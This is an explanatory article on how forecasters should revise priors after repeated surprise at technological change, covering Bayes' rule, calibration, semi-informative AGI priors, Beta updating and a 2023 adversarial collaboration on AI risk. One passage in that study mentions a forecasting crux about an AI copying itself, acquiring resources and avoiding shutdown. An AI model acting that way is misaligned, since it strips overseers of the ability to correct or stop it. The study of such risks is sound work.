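# How forecasters should update priors after repeated surprise at technological change

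## What do "prior" and "surprise" mean in forecasting?

Technological forecasting means estimating whether a technical development will happen, and by when. Companies, governments and researchers use these estimates to decide what to prepare for. Many forecasters state them as probabilities, which are easier to check against later events than words like "unlikely". A familiar problem is that a forecaster judges a technology very unlikely, sees it arrive, and then judges the next one just as unlikely. Her record seems relevant to her next forecast, but people disagree about how much weight it deserves and which of her beliefs it should change.

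For example, a forecaster might list ten technical developments, including a new kind of battery on sale in shops, a computer-designed drug passing its final trial, and a robot that can fold a basket of mixed laundry. She gives each a 10% chance of happening within two years. If her estimates are right, she should expect about one to happen. If four happen instead, she may have been unlucky, her estimates may all have been too low, or the four may share a cause that she missed. The probability she should give an eleventh development depends on how likely she thinks each explanation is.

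### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

Each 10% is a prior, the probability a forecaster gives a claim before seeing a particular piece of evidence. The posterior is her probability after taking that evidence into account. Both terms are relative to the evidence, so the posterior from one inference serves as the prior for the next, as noted on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI.

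Bayes' rule connects the two. Its simplest form uses odds, so that 10% becomes 1:9, one chance for and nine against:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose an independent laboratory reports that the battery's prototype survived a thousand charging cycles. The forecaster thinks such a report is six times as probable if the battery will reach the shops on time as if it will not. She multiplies her prior odds of 1:9 by 6:1 and gets 6:9, which raises her probability of an on-time release from 10% to 40%. She still thinks the battery is more likely to be late than on time.

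Evidence of the same strength moves a probability by different amounts depending on the prior. In an example from LessWrong's *Bayes rule*, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2:1 takes a forecaster from 50% to 67%, but from 10% only to 18%. A prior of exactly zero never moves, since zero times anything is zero. Statisticians call the advice to avoid zero for anything that could happen "Cromwell's rule". It matters for implausibility judgements, meaning verdicts that a technology is very unlikely to arrive, or to arrive by a given date. A working prototype can raise a forecaster's probability from one in a thousand, but not from zero.

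### Surprise and astonishment

In forecasting, a surprise is an outcome to which the forecaster had assigned a low probability, or one far from the value she forecast. By this definition, all four arrivals are surprises, regardless of how she felt when she heard of them.

Low probability alone is an unreliable test of surprise, because any outcome becomes improbable if it is described finely enough. In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, the philosophers Baras and Na'aman note that their abstract has exactly 190 words. Readers had no reason to expect that number, but it doesn't surprise them. Similarly, a forecaster who expects the battery in mid-March gives only a small probability to 14 March, but has no reason to rethink anything if it goes on sale that day. So forecasters have to write down the claim before they know the outcome and, for dates and quantities, judge surprise by how far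 the outcome is from the forecast.

Astonishment is a poor measure of how unlikely a forecaster thought an event was. Baras and Na'aman argue that the emotion is fitting when a fact is both unexpected and significant to the person, whether personally, morally or aesthetically. A video of a robot folding shirts may therefore amaze a forecaster more than a table of trial results, even if she gave both developments a 10% chance. Personal experience also affects expectations. The writer Benzon lived through the "AI winter" of the mid-1980s, when hopes for an earlier style of AI collapsed. In *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), he argues that living through such a collapse shapes a person's expectations far more than reading about it.

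Hindsight, by contrast, makes past surprises seem smaller. Yudkowsky's *Hindsight bias* (2007) describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski about a city that had not hired a watchman for a drawbridge. Of the people told only what the city had known beforehand, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to call for precautions. Of those also told that a flood had followed, 57% judged the city negligent, and an explicit warning against hindsight lowered that figure only to 56%. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review by Baruch Fischhoff, the psychologist who began this research, confirms that warnings have no discernible effect, though helping people reconstruct their earlier views might reduce the bias. Fischhoff worries that people who remember few surprises have little reason to question their judgement, and so go on to meet many more. The same worry applies directly to technology,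 because four arrivals that seemed unlikely in January can seem inevitable two years later, when the written forecast of 10% is the only remaining record of the error.

*Seeing Patterns in Randomness* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2018) defines an observation as surprising when it undermines the observer's existing model and points to some other cause. This is close to what people mean when they call a technology "a real surprise". But a forecaster needs to find out whether her model has broken down, so a definition that assumes it has would not help her. Defining surprise by the probability she gave the event in advance leaves a broken model as one possible explanation among several.

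### Calibration

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid defines it over a very long run of forecasts. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain.

A good forecaster will therefore sometimes be surprised. If the ten developments are independent of one another and 10% is the right figure for each, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them happens. The arrival of the laundry robot, which was given only 10%, is therefore very weak evidence that the forecaster was miscalibrated. A forecaster whose 10% events never happened would also be miscalibrated, because those probabilities were too high.

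A forecaster can be well calibrated without being skillful. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who every day states the long-run frequency of rain as the chance of rain. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A technology forecaster could do much the same by giving every proposal the average success rate for all proposals.

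Dawid cites work showing that experienced weather forecasters are, on the whole, well calibrated. They get a result every day, while someone who forecasts technology may wait years for ten. The statistician Joseph Kadane observed in a published comment on Dawid's article that no finite run of results can strictly settle what would happen in the long run. A short record is still evidence about calibration, but like other evidence, it has to be weighed against what one believed beforehand.

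### Three things people mean by "updating a prior"

Strictly speaking, a forecaster who sees new evidence keeps the same prior and combines it with the evidence to get a posterior. Yudkowsky's *Priors as mathematical objects* (2007) shows why this distinction matters, using an urn of red and white balls. Three people each give a 50% chance that the first ball will be red, and it is. One of them knows that the urn began with five balls of each colour, and now gives 4/9 for the next ball being red. Another started with no idea of the proportions, and now gives 2/3. The third believes that an independent coin toss decided each ball's colour, and stays at 1/2. Yudkowsky therefore treats the prior as all of a person's starting information, including how she will learn from what she sees. Similarly, two forecasters who each give ten events a 10% chance can respond quite differently when four of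 them happen, without either breaking a rule of probability.

The strict usage also helps forecasters correct past mistakes. Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* compares two rules for updating. Under the usual rule, each new piece of evidence modifies one's latest beliefs. Under the other, one returns to a fixed starting point and applies all the evidence at once. The rules give the same result for someone who has always updated correctly. If someone reacted wrongly to earlier evidence, the first rule carries the mistake forward, while the second removes it. So when a forecaster who dismissed her first three surprises meets a fourth, she should return to her starting point and work out what all four together imply.

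In ordinary talk, though, "updating a prior" is everywhere, and it covers at least three different revisions.

The simplest kind of update is **revising belief in one claim**. After the laboratory report, the forecaster raised her estimate for the battery from 10% to 40% and left her estimates for the drug and the robot unchanged. If the battery goes on sale, she may also raise her estimate for an electric aircraft that needs it, because one development helps cause the other.

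A more drastic revision is **replacing the model** that produced the forecasts. If the forecaster finds that she dismissed all four arrivals because she assumed that manufacturing costs fall slowly, she can drop that assumption and rebuild every forecast that relied on it. In remarks quoted by Benzon, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a similar change in his views on AI. He had once thought it foolish to expect human-level AI to emerge from more computing power, since someone would still have to discover how to use that power, which might take centuries. The success of deep learning, in which large networks learn from data, convinced him that the idea held more truth than almost anyone had imagined in 2000. He went from thinking that not everyone needed to worry about AI to thinking that everyone should. Benzon looked at GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020,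 and concluded instead that the space of possible minds was even larger than he had supposed. Both men said they had updated, but their surprise showed only that something in their picture was wrong, not what should replace it.

That freedom is also the weakness of replacing a model. In *Good if make prior after data instead of before*, the blogger dynomight defends the practice with an example about aliens. He starts with a 50% chance that aliens are on Earth, and thinks the evidence, many strange reports but no clear photograph, is equally improbable either way. Bayes' rule leaves him at 50%, which strikes him as absurd. He then divides the possibilities more finely and finds that only two of the new categories fit the evidence. In one, with a prior of 9%, there are no aliens and people tend to see things that are not there. In the other, with a prior of 1%, there are aliens who allow only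 blurry pictures. The posterior for aliens drops to 10%, although their total prior is still 50%. He would never have thought of those categories without seeing the evidence first. A commenter objected that a model made to fit the data uses the data twice and gives up the guarantees that make Bayesian reasoning attractive. The commenter proposed building the model on one part of the data and testing it on the rest. For the forecaster, that would mean explaining her four surprises with a new theory of costs, then trusting the theory only as far as it succeeds on her next ten questions.

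Most of the argument about repeated surprise concerns the remaining meaning, **revising belief in one's own reliability**. Here the forecaster assigns a probability to her judgements of implausibility being unreliable. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in ten that developments she considers 10% likely happen 30% of the time, and that otherwise they happen 10% of the time. She should already include this doubt in her forecasts, which raises each from 10% to 12%. An arrival is three times as probable if the doubt is justified, so one arrival raises the odds that it is justified from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%, and her next such forecast should be 15%. Each non-arrival multiplies the odds by 7/9, so four or five of them cancel one arrival.

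Unlike other revisions, this one can extend to unrelated subjects. Harrison, in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* (1977), argues that a person who is unsure of her own calibration will never regard any two events as independent. Robots and drug trials may have no causal connection, but the same person judged both implausible, so her mistake about one is some evidence that she was mistaken about the other. Transfer is the degree to which error on one question is evidence of error on another, and the forecaster's eleventh estimate depends heavily on how much transfer she assumes.

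Dawid found a logical difficulty in adjusting forecasts to reflect a forecaster's past record. Suppose she makes her forecasts one at a time and learns each result before making the next. If her probabilities are fully coherent, her tenth forecast already takes account of the first nine results and anything they imply about her judgement. Adjusting it again for her record would count the same results twice. Dawid proved that such a forecaster must be certain of her own long-run calibration, however badly she has done so far. He still thought she should treat her probabilities as a doctor would treat a diagnostic program, relying on them while they work and recalibrating or replacing them when they clearly do not, even though this breaks with strict coherence.

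This difficulty doesn't arise for the forecaster who wrote down all ten numbers in January, because she hadn't seen any of the results. For people who forecast as they go, Kadane's comment is more relevant than the theorem. Full coherence would require them to list every discovery they might hear of and say in advance how each would change their forecasts, which no one can do. In practice, a forecaster who says 10% usually bases it on an impression of the technology, its physics and its cost, without considering her past mistakes. If so, taking those mistakes into account corrects an omission and doesn't count any evidence twice. Dawid warned that this correction isn't guaranteed to improve forecasts.

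## Why do people find the same technology implausible, and how do their priors differ?

Suppose six people each gave the laundry robot a 10% chance of arriving within two years, all for different reasons. When it arrives, their forecasts look equally bad, but they haven't all made the same mistake. What each should change depends on why she thought the robot was implausible.

| Ground for doubt | Example | Would count against it | Would not |
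|---|---|---|---|
| A physical or mathematical barrier | Finding the best way to fold a crumpled heap would take any computer centuries | A robot that folds well with a rough method | A bigger budget |
| A low base rate | One in ten ambitious household robots reaches the shops on time | Several such robots arriving on time | One arriving on time |
| A missing component | No gripper can feel the edge of a thin cloth | A gripper that can | Better cameras or cheaper motors |
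| Past hype | Companies have released faked videos of folding robots before | A trial in ordinary homes, run by someone with nothing to sell | Another company video |
| Burden of proof | The makers have to show that it works | A demonstration that meets a standard she stated in advance | A theoretical argument that it should work |
| Sounding like science fiction | It resembles the robot maid in a film | Equally strange proposals arriving more often than she expected | People getting used to the idea |

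A missing component is the easiest of these grounds for doubt to test, because the sceptic has named the part that would change her mind. Other sceptics rely on a base rate, which they estimate from how often a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, succeeded. A base rate takes longer to test, because a rate of one in ten already allows for an occasional success.

Past hype is a weaker reason for doubt than it feels. If companies release impressive videos whether or not their robots work, a video has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should leave a forecaster's probability about where it was. Earlier failures do lower the odds, but she shouldn't count them again as hype if her base rate already includes them.

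The demand for proof is a rule about who has to produce the evidence, not an estimate of how likely the technology is. The rule makes sense for a shop manager deciding whether to order robots. It goes wrong when someone treats "nobody has shown me" as if it meant "very unlikely". A sceptic can also keep raising the standard of proof, so that no event counts against her view.

People's reasons for doubting a technology also affect how much a mistake about it teaches them about other technologies. An engineer who was wrong about grippers has learned little about batteries or drug trials. But someone who dismissed the robot because it sounded like a film has probably judged many other proposals the same way, so her mistake is a reason to reconsider those too.

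### The absurdity heuristic

Yudkowsky uses the term "absurdity heuristic" for people's habit of judging a claim less probable the more it departs from what seems typical. The heuristic usually works. For example, a claim that an object will fall upwards is probably false. Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* quotes at length a passage in which Yudkowsky describes when the heuristic becomes a bias.

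The rule of rejecting claims that seem absurd misleads people who know the underlying laws but trust appearances instead. Anyone who can calculate that a helium balloon will rise should believe the calculation, however odd the result looks. People make the same mistake when they reject a statistical study because its conclusion seems ridiculous. The rule also fails when the surface features of the world change over the period in question, as Yudkowsky thinks they usually do over fifty years. In 1913, for example, American prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud, partly because he had said that his company would soon send the human voice across the Atlantic.

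Yudkowsky claims that over the last few centuries, people would have predicted better by saying "I don't know" than by calling things absurd. He doesn't conclude that anything can happen. He notes that no "absurd" development of the 20th century broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists knew by 1850, although they later had to extend it to treat mass as a form of energy.

That claim is doubtful, because it depends on which proposals one counts. People remember the strange ideas that came true and forget most of the others. Suppose a sceptic gives every strange proposal a 1% chance, while someone who claims no knowledge gives each 50%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which penalises forecasters more the less probability they gave to what happened, the sceptic does worse only if more than about 15% of the proposals come true.

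The best defence of the heuristic is that most strange proposals fail. That justifies low probabilities, but not negligible ones. If 2% of strange proposals come true, a sceptic who gives each a one-in-a-million chance receives nearly three times the average penalty, under logarithmic scoring, of someone who gives each 2%.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, offers another defence of relying on absurdity. He had mocked Neom, a Saudi plan that included a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, and a reader asked whether he was just relying on absurdity. He replied that every argument relies on it somewhere. Even someone who carefully calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget would be assuming that the Saudis have no secret way to build it for a tenth of the cost, and he would dismiss that as absurd too. People can't question every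 assumption, so they have to decide where to stop.

Alexander admits that he has no great answer to when a person should stop considering an implausible idea. He mainly suggests keeping track of how often her predictions come true. If things she gives a 1% chance happen a third of the time, she is stopping too soon. He also suggests asking why an idea came to her attention. She can dismiss a guess that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, because nothing singled that number out. A proposal that a government or a team of engineers has spent years on deserves more scrutiny, if only to explain why they would pursue a bad idea.

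### Clarke's failures of nerve and imagination

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided mistaken claims of impossibility into two kinds. In a "failure of nerve", the sceptic has all the relevant facts but doesn't see or accept what they imply. In a "failure of imagination", she reasons correctly from the known facts, but the decisive fact hasn't been discovered yet and she doesn't allow for that possibility.

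Clarke's examples of failed nerve show how a claimed barrier can be wrong even when the mathematics is right. In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the true figure at roughly one ton. Campbell's arithmetic was correct, but he assumed a wasteful route and an acceleration so low that the rocket would burn most of its fuel overcoming gravity. The rocket pioneer Robert Goddard and others had published the correct results years earlier.

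Clarke's example of failed imagination is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Comte couldn't have foreseen the spectroscope, which reveals that composition from starlight. A forecaster can guard against Campbell's mistake by checking her assumptions against the work of people trying to build the machine, but she can guard against Comte's only by reserving some probability for discoveries she can't yet describe.

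Clarke also formulated a law that distinguished but elderly scientists are almost certainly right when they call something possible and very probably wrong when they call it impossible. He was partly joking, but impossibility is harder to show than possibility. A scientist needs only one working method to show that something is possible, but has to rule out every method, including those nobody has thought of, to show that it is impossible.

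One of Clarke's cases concerns repeated surprise directly. In 1936 the astronomer Richard van der Riet Woolley reviewed a book on space travel for *Nature*. The book's author had reminded readers that people once thought flight impossible too. Woolley replied that the analogy was misleading and dismissed the scheme as impracticable. Twenty years later, as the new Astronomer Royal, he called space travel "utter bilge", and Sputnik went up the following year. Woolley was wrong about rockets, but his objection wasn't foolish, because the success of aeroplanes is evidence about rockets only to the extent that people doubted both for similar reasons.

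Clarke concluded that calling an idea fantastic is no argument against it, and that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough. His cases can't support so strong a conclusion, because he collected mistaken claims that something was impossible and left out failed promises. He made at least one such promise himself, saying in a talk around 1970 that ultra-intelligent machines would probably exist by 2001.

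### Priors for something that has never happened

A forecaster can't look up how often a technology has arrived if it has never existed. One solution is to treat each year of effort as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. If she starts by considering every possible value of that chance equally likely, then after n years of failure, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1/(n + 2) probability of success in the next year.

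Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined Laplace's rule for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He notes that the field of AI is usually thought to have begun at Dartmouth in 1956, with AGI as one of its central aims. If AGI had not arrived after 70 years, in 2026, Laplace's rule would give it a 1/72 (1.4%) chance of arriving in the next year.

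That may look modest, but the rule has strange implications for the early years. A forecaster who used it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson therefore replaced the initial 50% with a "first-trial probability", f, which the forecaster chooses herself. The formula becomes:

chance next year = 1/(n + 1/f)

It is as if she had already watched 1/f trials and seen one success. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains this in terms of "virtual successes". With f = 1/100 and n = 70, the chance of AGI next year is 1/170, or 0.59%. With f = 1/1000, it is 1/1070, or 0.09%. Over the next ten years, the two forecasters would put the chance at 5.6% and 0.9%.

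The reference class determines f. A forecaster who thinks about half of comparably ambitious research goals succeed within a century should set f to roughly 1/100, and one who thinks only one in eleven do should set it to roughly 1/1000. Forecasters also have to decide when the effort began. They might start with Charles Babbage, who by Clarke's account had worked out the principles of automatic computing by 1819, or with the deep-learning boom that began around 2012. The table gives the resulting chance of success in the next year.

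| Start of the effort | Years without success by 2026 | Laplace's rule (f = 1/2) | f = 1/100 | f = 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1819 | 207 | 0.48% | 0.33% | 0.08% |
| 1956 | 70 | 1.4% | 0.59% | 0.09% |
| 2012 | 14 | 6.3% | 0.88% | 0.10% |

The start date affects the estimate a great deal under Laplace's rule but hardly at all when f is 1/1000. For the forecaster who sets f at 1/1000, seventy years of failure lower the yearly estimate only from 0.1% to 0.093%. Her scepticism therefore comes almost entirely from her reference class, even if she attributes it to people having promised AGI for seventy years.

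Years of failure also bear on whether AGI is possible at all. In the discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson imagines someone who starts out 20% sure that AGI is impossible and otherwise follows Laplace's rule. By 2020, she is more than 90% sure that it is impossible, and she gives it only a 1.6% chance of arriving by 2036. Laplace's rule led her to expect AGI so early that each year without it was strong evidence that it is impossible. If she had used f = 1/100, she would still be less than 30% sure.

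Davidson's central estimate in 2021 was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other plausible assumptions gave estimates from 1% to 18%. These figures are a starting point for a forecast because they leave out most of what people know about how close AI systems are to AGI. A forecaster still has to account for the rapid progress since 2021.

One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method useless, arguing that no event clearly counts as the "first trial" and that nobody can give it a sensible probability (f). The complaint has some force, because counting trials by calendar year gives the work of a few researchers in 1957 the same weight as that of a huge industry today. But a sceptic who refuses to choose f still implies a value for it once she says how likely AGI is next year and when the effort began, because the formula can then be solved for f.

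*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues that a single probability hides the difference between randomness and ignorance. Imagine a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. Someone could reasonably put their confidence in rolling a star at 1/6, since only one side definitely has a star, but answer 4/6 when asked whether a star could come up, since the three unseen sides might have stars too. CSET favours methods that report both figures, which it calls "Belief" and "Plausibility". Two people with identical information about a technology might therefore state very different priors, if one counts only what researchers have shown and the other counts everything they haven't ruled out.

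### The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, after a tournament in which specialists debated threats to humanity with superforecasters, generalists selected for their excellent records in forecasting tournaments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the tournament hardly moved either side. Some readers suspected that the two sides hadn't engaged deeply enough, so the institute tried again in the collaboration, with 22 people and a single subject.

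The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists, all of whom had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff recommended or approved participants for the concerned group. Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

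For eight weeks the participants read background material and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, would change their forecasts for 2100. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas and turned the 33 most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

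Their views barely moved. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to this slight convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited how policymakers and the public responded to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4. The groups did not simply misunderstand each other, since in a closing survey each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side did.

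The best shared crux was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

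Part of the explanation is that the average of a person's possible future estimates has to equal her present one. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance therefore can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising her estimate to 1%. The period from 2030 to 2100 also leaves plenty of time for things to go well or badly. But the organisers didn't ask how participants would respond if several unlikely events all happened, so the 5% figure doesn't show how a run of surprises would affect the gap.

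Some questions would have widened it. Participants considered how their forecasts would change if alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, became much less worried. One concerned participant would have halved a forecast of 30% to 15%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't have changed theirs. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so a change in their views might not be a reason to change his or her own.

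Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would by then outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. The groups disagreed about what would follow. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics expected robots to lag behind software, companies to adopt AI slowly, and many important tasks to still need people. They gave a 2% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2070, while the concerned group gave 43%. Their forecasts of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 30% for sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

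The two groups based these forecasts on different reference classes. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the arrival of more intelligent species, especially humans, whose spread led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. The groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics distrusted such arguments and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. In effect, the sceptics put the burden of proof on the other side, but they had also said which demonstrations would shift their views.

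The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so the sample can't show how common these views are. Such stubbornness also occurs outside debates about AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey that asked scholars in other collaborations whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. To explain the deadlock in the earlier tournament, Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to face an embarrassing result soon. Strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years.

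People can also state similar probabilities and treat them very differently. Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, pointed to a 2022 survey in which 48% of machine-learning researchers saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI's long-term effect would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. He thought their field still behaved as if everything would go well by default, and he attributed this to four differences in mindset.

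Bensinger thinks many researchers confuse a cautious-sounding prediction with a cautious decision. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, a cautious accountant for a toll bridge assumes that few cars will cross it, while a cautious engineer assumes that many heavy trucks will. Bensinger also thinks researchers wait for an unmistakable alarm when they should act on uncertain signs, and that they expect AGI to resemble familiar systems such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. In his view, they also think about extinction in a remote, abstract way that makes it seem less serious than smaller disasters.

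A commenter replied that the survey answers might not reflect real beliefs. The commenter argued that many researchers trust abstract arguments so little that they don't consider extinction a possible outcome, and give a number only because the survey requires one. If so, they have no settled prior to revise when an advance in AI surprises them. They would first have to start treating extinction as possible.

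## How far should a run of surprises move a forecast?

Suppose a forecaster gave each of ten developments a 10% chance, and four of them happened. Her forecast for an eleventh development of the same kind should now be between about 13% and 31%, and the more she trusted her original judgement, the lower it should be in that range. If the four developments shared a cause, or if someone picked the ten questions in a biased way, even the higher figure can fall back to about 10%.

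### An unknown rate

Suppose that a fixed share of the developments she rates at 10% happen, and call that share the true rate. If she were certain that the true rate was 10%, she would put the chance of four or more happening at 1.3%. If they did happen, she would blame bad luck and change nothing. To learn from the result, she has to treat the true rate as unknown.

Statisticians often describe this uncertainty with a Beta distribution, which spreads belief over every rate from 0% to 100%. The two numbers that set its shape work like counts of imagined past cases. Beta(1, 9) represents one arrival and nine non-arrivals, while Beta(10, 90) represents ten and ninety. Both average 10%, so they lead to the same forecast in January, but someone with Beta(10, 90) holds it much more firmly.

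To update, she adds the real cases to the imagined ones:

next forecast = (imagined arrivals + real arrivals) / (imagined cases + real cases)

With Beta(1, 9), her next forecast is (1 + 4)/(10 + 10), or 25%. With Beta(10, 90), it is (10 + 4)/(100 + 10), or 12.7%. Laplace's rule of succession is the same formula with one imagined success and one imagined failure. Some statisticians count the imagined cases differently, but this doesn't change the forecasts. In a tutorial for Stan, a statistical programming language, the counts are one less than the numbers in the prior, so Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate as equally likely, represents no past cases.

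The formula lets a forecaster replace the vague question of how open-minded to be with a more concrete one about how many past cases her belief is worth. If she has scored a hundred of her own 10% forecasts and found that ten came true, she can justify a Beta(10, 90) prior. A forecaster who has never checked may feel just as sure, but without a record to justify that confidence, she should move her forecast much further after seeing four arrivals in ten.

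The formula also assumes that the order of the results doesn't matter. She must think that four arrivals followed by six non-arrivals is as likely as any other sequence with the same totals. Statisticians call such events exchangeable. In *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, Poirier (2010) explains Bruno de Finetti's theorem that anyone who views an endless series of yes-or-no events this way is reasoning as if each were a toss of the same coin with an unknown bias. So this assumption requires only that she can't tell which of her 10% developments are better bets than the others, even if she doesn't believe that a "true rate" exists in the world.

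### Two possible rates

She might instead consider only two possibilities: that developments she rates at 10% happen 10% of the time, or that they happen 40% of the time. Suppose she starts with odds of 1:9 on the higher rate. Each arrival is four times as probable under the higher rate (0.4/0.1), and each non-arrival is two-thirds as probable (0.6/0.9). For four arrivals and six non-arrivals, the likelihood ratio is:

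4⁴ × (2/3)⁶ = 256 × 0.088 ≈ 22

Her odds go from 1:9 to about 22:9, a 71% probability that the higher rate is correct. Her next forecast should be the average of the two rates weighted by their probabilities, 0.71 × 40% + 0.29 × 10%, or about 31%. By the same reasoning, her forecasts in January should have been 13%, because she already had some doubt about the 10% figure.

The table shows what her next forecast would be after other results.

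| Arrivals out of ten | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(10, 90) | 10% or 40%, starting at 1:9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any results | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| 0 | 5% | 9.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 10.9% | 12% |
| 4 | 25% | 12.7% | 31% |
| 8 | 45% | 16.4% | 40% |

If she considers only two rates, 10% and 40%, two arrivals in ten lower her forecast slightly, from 13% to 12%, because that result fits the 10% rate better. Four arrivals raise it sharply. No result can raise it above 40%, because she never considered a higher rate.

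### When the evidence is weaker than it looks

These calculations treat the ten results as independent once the true rate is fixed. Suppose instead that all ten developments depended on the same cheap new chip, and that four of them followed within two years of its release. She misjudged only the chip, so the ten results amount to roughly one observation. A single hit has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises her odds from 1:9 to 4:9 and her next forecast to about 19%.

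Her forecast can even fall. If the chip explains the four arrivals but had nothing to do with the other six developments, she has one hit and six separate misses. The likelihood ratio is then 4 × (2/3)⁶, or 0.35, which favours the 10% rate. Her next forecast should be 11%, lower than the 13% she should have given in January.

Most cases fall between full independence and a single cause. If the results have a correlation of 0.2 given the true rate, ten of them carry about as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or 3.6, independent ones. A forecaster with a Beta(1, 9) prior would then move to about 18% instead of 25%. This discount applies only to what she learns about her own reliability. Her forecasts for other products that need the chip should rise because the chip now exists.

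Memory can distort the evidence much more than correlation does. Suppose she never wrote a list and remembers four technologies that she dismissed and that later arrived, but can't recall how many she dismissed in total. If she treats them as four arrivals out of four, the likelihood ratio is 256 to 1 in favour of the higher rate. But if she dismissed forty and forgot the 36 that never arrived, the ratio is about 8,500 to 1 in favour of the 10% rate.

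In Dawid's theorem about calibration, a forecaster can test herself on any subset of her forecasts, provided that she decides whether to include each one before she knows its result. If she could choose afterwards, she could make her record look terrible by including only the misses, or excellent by leaving them out. A list of famous mistaken predictions breaks this rule because its predictions were chosen for having failed.

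A complete written list can mislead too, if someone chose the questions because the technologies looked nearly ready. Suppose 25% of technologies chosen this way would arrive if her 10% forecasts are right for technology in general, and 50% would arrive if her forecasts are generally too low. Four arrivals in ten then favor the second hypothesis by a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. Her mistake was to ignore how the questions were chosen. She should raise her forecasts for the next list from the same source, but she has little reason to raise them for a proposal she comes across by chance.

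### From one field to another

Suppose all ten developments were in software, and the next question is about a new drug. If she lumps the two fields together, the drug also gets 31%, but if she keeps them entirely separate, it stays at 13%. Statisticians call these approaches "complete pooling" and "no pooling". They often prefer partial pooling, which gives each field its own rate but assumes the rates are somewhat similar.

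Stan's tutorial illustrates the choice with 18 baseball players from the 1970 season. Over each player's first 45 attempts, the average hit rate was 27%. Roberto Clemente hit 40% and Max Alvis 16%. For the rest of the season, complete pooling would predict about 27% for both men, while no pooling would predict roughly their own early rates. Clemente went on to hit 35% and Alvis 20%, both between their early rates and the group average, as partial pooling would predict.

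A model that pools in this way is called "hierarchical" because it has one level for the individual fields and another for what they have in common. *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* argued that doubt about one's own calibration links all of one's forecasts, and a hierarchical model lets the forecaster quantify that link. Suppose she sees one chance in ten that she generally underrates new technology, and that each field's true rate is either 40% or 10%. The chance that a field has the higher rate is 55% if she does underrate new technology and 5% if she doesn't. With these numbers, her starting forecast in every field is 13%, as before.

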